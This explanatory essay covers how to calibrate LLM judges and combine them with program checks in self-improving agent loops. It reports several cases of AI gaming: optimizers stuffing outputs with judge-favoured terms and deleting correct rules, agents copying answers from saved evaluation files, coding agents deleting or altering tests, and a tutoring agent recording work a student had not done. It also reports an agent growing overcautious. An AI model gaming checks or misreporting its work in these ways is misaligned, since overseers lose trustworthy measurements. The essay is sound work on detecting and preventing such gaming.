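To calibrate a judge, researchers compare a sample of its verdicts with evidence that came from neither the judge nor the agent. They measure how often the judge is wrong and correct its scores accordingly. The correction holds only for outputs similar to those in the sample, and a self-improving agent's outputs keep changing.

### Where the evidence comes from

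The most direct evidence is a sample of the agent's output that experts have graded. This assumes that the experts are right. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) state this assumption openly in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They treat human verdicts as the truth and assume that people either agree or have a rule for settling disagreements.

In professional work, experts often disagree. *PRBench* (2025) had two experts and several LLM judges mark which rubric criteria each answer met on 101 tasks. Agreement between the experts, measured by kappa, was 0.59, and GPT-4.1's average agreement with them was 0.61. When GPT-4.1 disagrees with an expert, the expert may therefore be wrong.

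Expert grading is also hard to repeat. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of business decisions, warns that another group of experts would give different numbers, and that adding newer models gets harder as the original experts become unavailable. Developers sometimes have people label a few items and a model label the rest, so part of a judge's measured agreement is with another model. In the production system that *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes, people scored 15 of 54 code-quality items, and a model calibrated on their scores labeled the other 39.

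Judges from other model families cost much less than experts. Relying on them assumes that different models make different mistakes, which is often untrue.

A third source of evidence is the subset of tasks whose answers a program can check. Developers can compare the judge with the program on these tasks after every change to the agent, with almost no extra work. Applying the result to the remaining tasks assumes that the judge errs about as often on them.

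### Sensitivity, specificity and the corrected pass rate

A pass-or-fail judge can make two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of good work that it accepts, and its specificity is the share of bad work that it rejects. If θ is the true pass rate, the judge accepts good work and bad work in these proportions:

observed pass rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms in θ gives

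observed pass rate = θ × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + 1 − specificity

and therefore

θ = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Suppose a judge passes 80% of an agent's work and has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60. The true pass rate is then 0.40 / 0.55, or 72.7%.

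The denominator, called Youden's J, is the difference between how often the judge accepts good work and how often it accepts bad work. Here J is 0.55, so a real gain of 10 points raises the observed rate by only 5.5 points. When J is zero, the verdicts contain no information about quality. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns that a judge can look accurate and still have a low J. For example, a judge that accepts everything is right 95% of the time if 95% of the work is good, but its J is zero.

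Now suppose that the agent learns to fail in ways that the judge tends to miss. It fails as often as before, but the judge's specificity falls from 0.60 to 0.40. The observed pass rate becomes

0.727 × 0.95 + 0.273 × 0.60 = 0.855

The loop records a gain of 5.5 points, although the agent is no better. Correcting the observed 85.5% with the old specificity of 0.60 gives 82.6%, which increases the false gain to almost 10 points. This happens because the formula divides every error in the observed rate by J, including errors from outdated calibration. With the new specificity of 0.40, the formula gives 72.7% again. Developers therefore have to collect new labels on the current agent's output.

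### What happens when calibration is reused

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured the effect of using one calibration for two models. LLM judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, which have known answers. On the biology questions, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the Mistral Large judge scored Gemma 12.7 points below Qwen. Correcting both scores with the same error rates widened this false deficit to 33.0 points (95% confidence interval 19.4 to 49.3). The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so no single set of error rates could fit both.

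Two versions of the same agent usually differ less than Gemma and Qwen do. But a self-improvement loop favors versions whose mistakes the judge accepts, and Fiedler's comparison involved no such selection.

Judges also become outdated even when no model is optimized against them. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges to pick the correct one of two answers to hard math problems. The training answers came from older models that solved 17% to 26% of the problems. All nine judges were 0.9 to 6.2 points less accurate on answers from newer models that solved 42% to 50%. Retraining on the newer models' answers improved all nine judges by 0.3 to 7.6 points, so outdated training data explains at least part of the drop, though the newer answers may also be harder to judge.

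Detecting such a change takes many labels. If experts grade 200 random outputs from the agent in the example, only about 55 will be bad, and specificity can be estimated only from those 55. The estimate would have a 95% margin of error of about 13 points either way, so even a fall from 0.60 to 0.40 between two such samples would be barely distinguishable from chance.

### Confidence intervals

A corrected score is uncertain both because the judge graded a limited number of outputs and because experts labeled a limited number. Write s for sensitivity, c for specificity and p for the observed pass rate. If the judge grades n outputs, and the labeled sample contains m₀ bad and m₁ good ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

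[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² c(1 − c)/m₀ + θ² s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s + c − 1)²

The 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of this on either side of the estimate. For the judge in the example, with 200 random labels and 1,000 judged outputs, the margin is about 9 points. Running the judge on a million outputs makes the first term negligible, but the margin is still about 8 points because the other two terms depend only on the labels.

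Lee and colleagues tested a slightly adjusted version of this interval in simulations with 200 labels and 1,000 judged outputs. It contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while an ordinary interval around the raw score almost never did. They also tried it on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to confirm most single improvements to an agent.

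*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's error rates into a constrained maximum-likelihood estimate, the pass rate that best explains the data within set limits. An extension lets the error rates differ between kinds of output.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference estimates the judge's average error directly, without separating it into sensitivity and specificity. The judge grades many outputs, and experts label a small random sample of the same agent's work. The estimate is

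θ = (judge's average on N unlabeled outputs) + (average of expert label − judge's verdict on n labeled outputs)

Suppose the judge passes 80% of 10,000 unlabeled outputs. On 200 outputs labeled by experts, the judge passes 164 (82%) and the experts pass 150 (75%). The judge's pass rate was 7 points too high on the labeled sample, so the corrected estimate for the unlabeled outputs is 80% − 7 points, or 73%. This is lower than the experts' 75% because the judge's higher pass rate on the labeled sample suggests that those outputs were slightly better than usual.

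The variance of the estimate is

Var(judge's verdict)/N + Var(expert label − judge's verdict)/n

A large N makes the first part small. The second part is small only if the judge's verdicts closely follow the experts'. If they don't, the estimate can be less precise than one from the labels alone. A tuned version avoids this by multiplying the judge's contribution by a weight λ, which is near zero when the judge's verdicts are almost unrelated to the experts'. With enough data to estimate the best weight, the judge can't make the estimate less precise.

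Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the correction by sensitivity and specificity. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the tuned version of prediction-powered inference reaches the lowest variance that their general model allows. The table applies the formulas to the judge in the example, with labels for 200 randomly chosen outputs and an unlimited number of judged outputs.

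| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | ±6.2 points |
| Correction by sensitivity and specificity | ±8.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±5.2 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | ±4.9 points |

The correction does worse than ignoring the judge because it uses the labels only to measure the judge's error rates, and not as direct evidence of the agent's pass rate. Lee and colleagues found the same problem on Chatbot Arena, where none of seven judges was accurate enough for the corrected score to beat human labels alone. Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. On AlpacaEval, another chatbot benchmark, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

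The older correction has an advantage when the labels come from a set with a different pass rate. Suppose experts labeled an earlier agent that passed 50% of its tasks, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity have not changed. The judge would have passed 67.5% of that agent's work, which is 17.5 points too high. Prediction-powered inference would subtract those 17.5 points from the judge's 80% pass rate for the new agent and report 62.5%. The older correction would give the right answer, 72.7%.

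But optimizing against a judge can change its sensitivity and specificity, so a self-improving agent needs fresh labels with either method. With them, the tuned version of prediction-powered inference is usually the better choice. In Fiedler's biology comparison, with separate labels for each model, it was the only method that ranked Gemma ahead. It still estimated the lead at about 15 points when the actual lead was 4.8, which suggests that no formula can fully correct for a very poor judge.

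### How many labels a judge can save

If r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, a judge with unlimited verdicts makes each expert label worth at most

1 / (1 − r²)

labels. For the judge in the example, r² is 0.375, so 200 labels plus the judge are worth about 320 labels alone. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that no unbiased method using random samples of pass-or-fail verdicts can do better than this.

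They also proved that r² is at most 0.5 when the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the agent. Such a judge can therefore at most halve the number of labels needed, however many outputs it grades.

Mistaken rejections limit how much a judge can add to independent labels. Suppose an agent gets 90 of 100 tasks right, and a judge grades 90 of the 100 correctly. In the most favorable case, the judge rejects all ten wrong answers along with ten right ones. Half of its rejections are then mistakes, and each independent label combined with the judge's grades is worth 1.8 labels used alone. If the agent and judge are both right 99% of the time, the value rises to 1.98, and it stays below 2 even if both become equally more accurate.

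In Dorner and colleagues' experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, the value of a label almost always stayed below 2, and was often much lower on MMLU. It exceeded 2 when leading models of the time judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a verdict helped somewhat, but the limit of 2 still held when the judge was weaker than the model it graded.

The limit doesn't apply when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. If the judge makes only half as many mistakes as the agent, each label can be worth up to four labels. Developers may also need fewer labels if they choose which outputs to label, though Dorner and colleagues found that dividing the tasks into groups first rarely removed the limit in practice.

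A judge weaker than the agent can also rank two versions in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and marks an agent right whenever their answers match. Version A gets those 80 right and 10 of the other 20. Version B gets the same 80 right and 15 of the other 20. On those 20 questions, the judge marks correct answers wrong and wrong answers right, so it gives A a score of 90 and B a score of 85, and a loop guided by it would reject B, the better version. As long as a version still gets the first 80 right, every further improvement lowers its score.

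### Panels of judges

Developers often use several judges in the hope that their errors will cancel. Suppose k judges are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error is then (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k times that of one judge, so the panel is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Five judges with a correlation of 0.6 are worth 5/3.4, or about 1.5. No number of further judges can raise this above 1/ρ, which is about 1.7.

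Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation among nine judge models from seven families. MNLI is a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and the correct answer to each was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation on MNLI was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent votes. SNLI has the same kind of question, AlphaNLI involves choosing the more plausible of two explanations, and RewardBench involves choosing the better of two answers.

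| Task | Majority vote of nine judges | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% |

If the judges had made independent mistakes, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time on MNLI. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges barely helped. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

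Other measured gains are also small:

- *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) combined four judges under three conditions. The largest gains over the most accurate single judge were 1.0, 2.3 and 1.7 points.
- *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests judgments about advertising in chatbot answers, compared a vote of eight judges with the best one in two settings. The vote scored 47.9% against 48.1% in one, and 50.4% against 50.3% in the other. A small judge trained on human preferences did better than the vote.
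- In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, going from one vote to five by the same small Qwen model raised accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

A panel is still useful when nobody knows which judge is best, since identifying the best one requires labeled examples. On MNLI, Kohli's panel beat its average member by about 4.5 points. According to Kohli, an influential 2024 paper by Verga and colleagues that favored panels compared them with the average judge, so the two results don't conflict.

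Choosing judges that make different mistakes can slightly improve a panel's accuracy. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges were equivalent to only 2.0 to 2.2 independent votes by a similar measure. They then replaced at most two members in panels of the five or seven most accurate judges. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points, even though the new members were individually less accurate, because the judges they replaced had largely repeated the others' verdicts.

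Disagreement within a panel of judges can help identify which outputs experts should label. Kohli's panel of nine was wrong on 36.9% of the MNLI questions on which any judge disagreed and on 9.1% of those on which all nine agreed. If the judges' mistakes had been independent, the second figure would have been about 0.02%. Experts therefore need to check some unanimous verdicts too. If they label a larger share of the disputed outputs than of the others, the estimate of the judge's accuracy has to give each disputed label less weight, or it will be too low.

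### When only some tasks can be checked

A judge can be accurate on tasks that a program can check but unreliable on others. Checkable tasks usually have a definite answer, which a capable judge can work out and compare with the agent's, but an essay or a research plan has no such answer.

The best test of this assumption would measure the same judge's error rates on both kinds of task, with experts grading the tasks that have no program to check them. The available evidence is less direct. In the comparison of five judges with three people described earlier, the judges did much worse on subjective rubrics than on one with checkable criteria. Their performance was measured relative to how well the people agreed with each other, so the people's disagreements about taste don't fully explain the difference.

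A judge's reliability can differ just as much between two subjects that both have answer keys. In Fiedler's study, a Gemma 4 31B judge had a J of 0.64 on Gemma 3's math answers but only 0.18 on its biology answers, even though the questions came from one benchmark and had the same format. A developer who calibrated this judge on math would have badly overestimated its reliability on biology. Singh and colleagues found that their judges were somewhat less accurate on math problems that were not in the judges' training data, so accuracy on familiar questions can overstate accuracy on new ones.

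Self-improvement can widen the difference between a judge's specificity on checkable tasks and its specificity on other tasks. If the loop runs tests on the checkable tasks and uses a judge for the others, the tests remove many of the tricks that would fool the judge on the checkable tasks. The same tricks can spread in the other tasks, where only the judge can catch them. The judge's specificity may then fall on those tasks while staying high on the checkable ones.

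Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 on all tasks, but its specificity is 0.90 on checkable tasks and 0.40 on uncheckable ones. If the agent's true pass rate on the uncheckable tasks is 50%, the judge will pass 77.5% of them. Correcting that rate with the specificity from the checkable tasks gives 79.4%, which is further from the true 50%.

The verifiable subset is more useful as a warning. If the judge begins to accept work that fails its tests, developers have good reason to distrust its other verdicts, but a stable error rate on that subset doesn't show that the other verdicts are sound. To check those, developers need expert labels on the tasks that tests can't verify, and a small number of labels can reveal a large error. If experts graded 50 random outputs in this example, they would find about 25 bad ones. The calibration predicts that the judge would accept two or three of those,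 but it would actually accept about 15.

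## How should tests and judges be combined, and which decides?

When a program can check part of a task, the check should usually act as a gate, and the judge should rank only the work that passes. A high score from the judge then can't make up for a failed test. This works only if the test is sound, because the judge can't overturn a faulty test's result.

### A weighted sum and a gate

Suppose an agent writes financial reports. A script recomputes the figures and gives 1 if they are all correct and 0 otherwise, and an LLM judge scores the prose from 0 to 1. A weighted sum might combine them like this:

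score = 0.3 × figures + 0.7 × prose

| Report | Figures | Prose | Weighted sum | Gate, then prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.5 |
| B | Wrong | 1.0 | 0.70 | Rejected |

The sum ranks the wrong report first, while the gate rejects it. With these weights, a wrong report wins whenever its prose score exceeds a correct report's by more than 0.43 (0.3 ÷ 0.7). A judge that overrates a confident tone could produce much of that difference even if the prose is no better.

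Giving the figures more than half the weight prevents this if the check is a single pass or fail, but not if the script gives partial credit. With ten figures, and weights of 0.6 for the figures and 0.4 for the prose, each wrong figure lowers the total by 0.06 points, which a prose score 0.16 higher more than offsets.

Melnyk and Dai (2026), in *Driving the Agent Quality Flywheel from Your Coding Agent*, give an example from Google. A user of a travel-planning agent changed a hotel request to dorm rooms at a particular hostel, and the agent offered its earlier results again. The automated judge marked the relevant criterion as failed, but the other four passed, so the overall score was still 0.80. The developers then measured separately how often the agent ignored such changes. After they added three sentences to its instructions, the rate fell from 21% to 5% on 25 simulated conversations.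 A language model also produced this measure, so developers can score an important criterion on its own, instead of averaging it with the others, even when no program can check it.

A loop with a gate on each piece of work can still adopt a change that makes the agent wrong more often. Suppose one version of the report writer gets the figures right 95% of the time, with an average prose score of 0.6, and another gets them right 80% of the time, with an average prose score of 0.9. If every wrong report scores zero, the averages are 0.57 and 0.72, so the loop would adopt the second version, which makes four times as many wrong reports. To prevent this, the loop needs a second gate to reject any change that lowers the share of correct reports.

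*From Absolute to Relative* (2026) ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one. It then ranks shorter correct answers above longer ones, and uses a reward model's preference only to order answers of similar length. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) splits the criteria in a single rubric between a program and an LLM judge. For each checkable criterion, a language model extracts the relevant part of the response and the program verifies it. The judge grades the other criteria.

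### How the two rules compare in training

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how training an agent to maximize a summed score can make its answers worse. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions, with a reward that added up the rubric criteria each answer met. Its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on HealthBench's case-specific criteria, which resemble those used in training, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on physician-written criteria that were not used in training. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

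The researchers could see the cause before any training by editing the original model's answers and scoring them again. Naming an extra medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Easy criteria earned as much reward as difficult ones, so the reward encouraged the model to meet the easy ones.

The researchers then grouped the same criteria so that an answer earned credit for a group only if it met every criterion in it. This recovered about a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria, while making the answers 42% shorter recovered almost none. Their full method also rewrote each group as one description and added conditions that cancel its credit, such as delaying urgent care. This method scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, better than 26.0 but still well below the untrained model. A language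 model graded the answers on both sets of criteria, so these results don't directly show what physicians would think of them.

Tu, Li and Wen (2026) compared a gate with a weighted sum in *H²R*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on math problems with a reward that combined correctness with a judge's score for the reasoning. The model trained with a strict gate, which gave incorrect answers no reward, solved 45.7% of the test problems, compared with 41.3% for a softer gate and 39.1% for a weighted sum. Without the gate, 34.2% of incorrect answers had high scores for their reasoning.

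The results differ in the expected direction, but only slightly. Training used 105 of the dataset's 151 problems, and the three results correspond to 21, 19 and 18 correct answers on the remaining 46. The gate was also an LLM judge with a reference proof, because most of the problems asked for a proof. The experiment therefore compares ways of combining scores, not a program with a judge.

A system can also use a gate and a sum together. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Change*, trained a tutoring agent that keeps files and records for each student. Before training, a judge approved the content of its work in 169 of 180 trials, but in 77 of those the agent had broken a rule about the records. In one, it wrote a good handout on probability and then updated the student's profile as if the student had done some work. They used this reward:

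R = (1 − C) × (0.35T + 0.35P + 0.30J)

C is 1 if a program finds a serious violation, such as an unsupported change to the student's profile, and 0 otherwise. T is the share of required actions that the agent carried out, P is the share of rules about their order that it followed, and J is the judge's score. A serious violation reduces the reward to zero, but incomplete work without a violation still earns partial credit.

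After training, the agent fully succeeded in 145 trials, up from 92. The judge approved almost the same number as before, so a score based only on content would have barely changed. But Wang and colleagues didn't train a version without the gate, so the improvement could have come from checking the records at all, rather than from how the reward combined the results.

### Wahi's production study

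Wahi's *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, from September 2026, describes several months of running loops like these in a company. One kind of loop rewrote the prompts of agents that reviewed contracts and other documents, and another rewrote the prompt of a judge that scored code quality. Wahi lists eleven ways in which the scores were wrong, and four clearly show what an optimizer does with a wrong score.

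In one case, a judge compared the agent's explanations with those of human reviewers. The optimizer added a standard opening to every explanation, full of terms the judge scored highly. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent did not get better at finding problems in contracts.

In another case, a program that imported human reviews labeled contracts acceptable unless it found a particular piece of text. One contract lacked required tax clauses. The reviewer had said so in a comment, but the program still labeled the contract acceptable. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, and the judge marked the report as a mistake because it didn't match the label. The optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt.

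The loop that improved the code-quality judge once replaced the judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote replies without scores, and the program that read them filled in a default of 3 out of 5 each time. These defaults happened to be closer to the reference scores than the original judge's scores were, with an average error of 0.92 instead of 0.96. The loop selected the placeholder as the best version of the rubric.

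In the last case, agents that could read files cheated by finding saved results from earlier evaluations and copying the expected answers. They scored 100% on a set of 47 contract cases, while the same agent scored 68.1% in an isolated environment without the files. On five other sets, agents that read the answers also scored 100%, while the isolated scores ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%.

Replacing the judge with a program would not have solved every problem. Only the first of these cases depended on a judge favoring certain words. The others came from a wrong label, a careless default in a program and an unprotected file. Other fixed checks in the study also made mistakes. One accepted a quotation only if at least half of the different words in the quotation and the reference combined appeared in both. If the reference had 40 different words and the agent quoted only the 15 that mattered, the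 overlap would be 15/40, or 37.5%, and the agent would fail.

The judges also made serious mistakes. One scored a service 4 out of 5 for robustness even though it would run out of memory under load; a human expert scored it 1. Another praised a program's error handling as defensive when the code silently discarded every error.

### Attempts to improve the judge

Wahi tried to fix the code-quality judge by rewriting its rubric. With the original rubric, the judge matched the reference score exactly on 46.3% of 54 code directories. Four rewrites brought no gain, and agreement was 42.6% after the last. Wahi then changed only the order of the judge's output, so that the reasons came before the score, and agreement rose to 51.9%. Wahi's explanation is that when a judge gives its score first, it writes its reasons to justify that score.

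This change takes little effort and is probably worth making, but the evidence for it is weak. The rise from 42.6% to 51.9% amounts to five directories, and the final result is only three directories better than the original rubric's. Each figure comes from one run, and a model produced most of the reference scores.

The judge agreed with the human scores on 12 of the 15 directories (80%) that Wahi used to tune its prompt. That leaves only 16 matches among the other 39 (41%). The prompt may have fit the tuning examples too closely, although the change from human to model-made scores could explain some of the difference.

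### PROCTOR

Wahi's remedy is a system called PROCTOR, in which no component both proposes and applies a change. Each round goes through five steps:

1. A model called the Critic reads the failed training cases and explains what went wrong.
2. Another model, the Optimizer, drafts a small edit to the agent's prompt. It has no tools and can't run or apply the edit.
3. Fixed checks reject an edit that adds too much text, tells the agent to read files or run commands, or changes the required output format.
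4. An LLM judge called the Teacher reviews the edit, for example to decide whether a new rule is general or only fits one training case.
5. A coordinating agent, the only one with tools, applies an approved edit and runs the evaluation again. It restores the old prompt if the pass rate has fallen.

If the fixed checks reject an edit, the Teacher can't overrule them. The Teacher can reject an edit that passes the checks, but its approval doesn't guarantee that the edit will stay. With M as the result of the fixed checks, T as the Teacher's verdict and R as the pass rate on training cases, the rule is:

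- apply the edit only if M = 1 and T = 1
- keep it only if R(new prompt) ≥ R(old prompt)

This order also saves money. The fixed checks cost almost nothing. In one round on 100 cases, the three models used about 15,000 tokens to diagnose, write and review an edit, while the evaluation used about 45 million.

Over roughly 50 rounds, Wahi counted 13 interventions.

| Reason for the intervention | Number |
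|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the edit | 6 |
| The edit told the agent to use files or commands | 3 |
| The edit added too many examples | 2 |
| The edit replaced the rubric with a placeholder | 1 |
| An agent passed a case that should have been impossible | 1 |

The Teacher had approved all six edits that lowered the pass rate, including one that reduced it from 88.9% to 33.3%. These cases are the study's best evidence for letting a measured result override a judge, since even a careful reader may fail to predict how a new prompt will behave.

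The total of 13 somewhat overstates how much damage the fixed checks prevented. A check rejected the two edits with too many examples because it allowed only one example, while the Optimizer's instructions allowed three. Wahi also counts the placeholder rubric as an intervention, but says elsewhere that the loop had selected it and a person found the problem.

The final gate also has a weakness. It compares two pass rates, but LLM judges decide many of the passes. The edit that added terms the judge rewards would have satisfied this gate because it raised the pass rate. PROCTOR also holds out some cases that the Optimizer never sees, but if the same judge grades them, their scores would probably rise too.

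The study has other limits. All the agents and judges came from one model family. The sets had 9 to 100 cases, though most had fewer than 20, and each pass rate came from a single run. On the largest set, an optimization run improved the pass rate by 11.1 points on the training cases and 10.5 on the held-out ones. Wahi considers this good evidence that the gain was real, but 10.5 points is only two of 19 cases, and rerunning a set could change the result by one case. The study also doesn't compare PROCTOR's results with an ordinary optimizer's.

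*AskALCF* (2026) follows a similar rule in an assistant for users of a supercomputing center. Experts correct the assistant's answers and explain why, and the system turns their explanations into proposed changes. It adopts a change only if the cases the change was meant to fix improve and a set of control cases stays stable. This check uses fixed expert answers from separate sessions. The control cases, like PROCTOR's final step, are there because an edit that fixes one problem can easily cause another.

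### Cases that no honest agent can pass

The answer key for one of Wahi's contract cases mistakenly required agents to report an ordinary period in the opening text as a serious violation. No sensible reading of the contract would lead to that answer, so any agent that passed must have obtained it some other way. This was how Wahi discovered that agents were reading the saved results.

PROCTOR now includes such cases on purpose. If a set has 47 cases and one of them is impossible, an honest agent can pass at most 46, or 97.9%. A score of 100% triggers an investigation before the system accepts any change. The method can reveal a leak that nobody thought to look for, because it doesn't depend on how the agent got the answer.

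The impossible case detects only this kind of cheating. An agent that raises its score with words the judge favors, for example, would still fail that case and go undetected. An agent could also avoid detection by copying the answers to every case except that one, though Wahi hasn't seen this happen.

Someone who doesn't know why the impossible cases were included might repair them, since Anthropic advises developers that a task a capable model never passes is usually broken. These cases should also be left out of the failures given to the optimizer. Otherwise the loop may change the agent in an attempt to pass them, just as it deleted correct tax rules to match a wrong label.

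### Judges as detectors of gaming

A judge can also catch an agent that passes its tests by cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways to detect this: hidden tests, a check for changes to the test files, and LLM judges that read the finished code. Coding agents were given 154 difficult contest problems in folders where they could read and change the tests. People then reviewed the solutions that any detector had flagged.

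The hidden tests produced errors in both directions. Fourteen solutions passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven of these were reward hacking, three used shortcuts that didn't solve the general problem, and four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. Three more shortcut solutions, all from Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4, passed the hidden tests too. One solution from the same agent handled small inputs correctly and printed 0 for all large ones, on the assumption that most large test cases had that answer.

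The check on test files found six cases, all from Gemini CLI. In five, the agent deleted the files after its solution had passed. In the sixth, it changed the testing program, but its solution was correct anyway. So the check found unwanted behavior but no false success. It can't detect an agent that writes the expected answers into its own code.

The judges did best at detecting reward hacking. Reviewers confirmed 12 cases among 308 solutions from Codex and Claude Code. On problems with clear requirements, a GPT-5 judge raised one false alarm and missed no known cases. On the few problems whose tests were wrong or accepted only one of several valid answers, it raised two false alarms and missed two cases. A judge can recognize a suspicious shortcut by reading the code, even when no test exposes it.

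These results probably overstate how well judges would do on larger projects. Contest solutions are short, and Gabor and colleagues report that a similar benchmark, ImpossibleBench, found judges much less reliable on SWE-bench problems. Reviewers checked only some of the solutions that no detector had flagged, so they could have missed cases that every detector also missed. The agents also hadn't trained against these judges. If a loop rewarded them for avoiding the judge's objections, they might learn to hide their shortcuts.

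A judge can therefore reject work that passes the tests or send it to a person, but it shouldn't be able to approve work that fails a sound test. The Red Queen Gödel Machine used a learned code reviewer alongside its tests, but it beat a search with a fixed evaluator by only two tasks on its main coding benchmark.

### When a gate is too strict

A weighted sum can still give the right result when one of its scores is wrong, but a gate that wrongly fails an answer rejects it regardless of the other scores. In an example from Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of published research, partly because the grader rejected 96.12 when the reference answer was 96.124991. The score rose to 95% after researchers fixed this and other problems and gave the model a less restrictive harness.

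The risk of rejecting good work grows with the number of gates. If each of ten gates wrongly rejects 3% of good work, and their errors are independent, together they reject 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. A gate should therefore check essential requirements, such as correct figures, and not details such as the number of decimal places.

Strict gates also make training harder. *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026) describes a reward that multiplies the results of all the pass-or-fail criteria, so one failure makes it zero. An agent that meets each of ten independent criteria 80% of the time would earn this reward 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the time. If the agent succeeds at a very hard task once in 100 attempts, and training compares eight attempts at a time, all eight fail about 92% of the time. They then get the same reward, so the agent learns nothing from them.

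*What Broke & Why* uses a gradual gate to reduce this problem. It multiplies the reward for good behavior by

f × 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

where f measures how closely the answer matches the correct one, from 0 to 1. A completely wrong answer still earns nothing for good behavior, but a half-correct answer has a multiplier of about 0.31 and a correct one 0.73. A gradual gate can bring back some of the problems of a sum, since very good behavior can again make up for a less accurate answer. Developers can limit this by using partial credit only while the agent trains, then applying a strict gate when they decide whether to adopt the new version.

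### Do gates favor whatever is easy to check?

A common objection is that a gate makes the agent concentrate on the checkable part of its task and neglect the rest. In *Right in the Right Way*, for example, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to fix faulty programs, with unit tests as the only reward. The model learned to rewrite whole programs, even though its instructions were to correct the existing code. The new programs often passed the tests, but a programmer would have had to review far more code than the fix required.

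This is a good argument against using tests alone, but a gate can leave room for other qualities. Damani and colleagues also trained a second model to tell human fixes from the agent's, and multiplied the two signals:

reward = (1 if the tests pass, otherwise 0) × (probability that a person wrote the fix)

Once a fix passes the tests, the agent can increase its reward only by making the fix look more like a human one. Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, about as high as with tests alone. The edits also stayed close in size to human edits, a quality the tests didn't measure, although a fix that looks human isn't necessarily good.

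In another experiment, the learned signal made up for a faulty test. The agent had to solve arithmetic puzzles but could also change the test file. When the researchers trained it on the test result alone, it cheated in more than 96% of its solutions, even with a KL penalty. With the multiplied reward, it cheated in about 1%, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. Adding the two signals worked much worse, because a cheating solution still received full credit from the test. In the bug-fixing experiment, adding and multiplying gave similar results, so the choice between them matters most when an agent can earn one signal without the other.

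Developers can also design a check so that passing it earns nothing. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) does this for a model that makes images. When a check finds a known trick, it cancels any positive reward from the preference model; otherwise, the reward stays the same. An image with a preference reward of 0.8 drops to 0 if it contains the trick, while one at −0.3 stays at −0.3. Once an image passes, doing better on the check can't raise its score, so the check doesn't become another target for the model.

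An agent trained with a gate can still become too cautious. Wang and colleagues' tutoring agent improved from 13 to 30 successes in 30 trials on explanations, where it mostly had to leave the student's profile alone. But on feedback tasks that required careful changes to the profile, it succeeded in 12 of 30 trials both before and after training. On two small groups of tasks that involved updating preferences or reminders, it fell from six successes in six trials to four. These groups are too small to show a real decline, but the pattern suggests that the agent learned to avoid forbidden changes more easily than it learned to make the right ones.

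Anthropic had a similar problem when it evaluated web search in Claude. A test that only checks whether the model searches when it should can produce a model that searches for almost everything. Its developers therefore included both questions that need a search and questions that don't. This balance helps, but it may not be enough, since the tutoring agent's training also included tasks that required changes. Where no program can tell a good change from a bad one, the judge still has to decide among the work that passes the tests, and its scores need to be corrected against expert labels.
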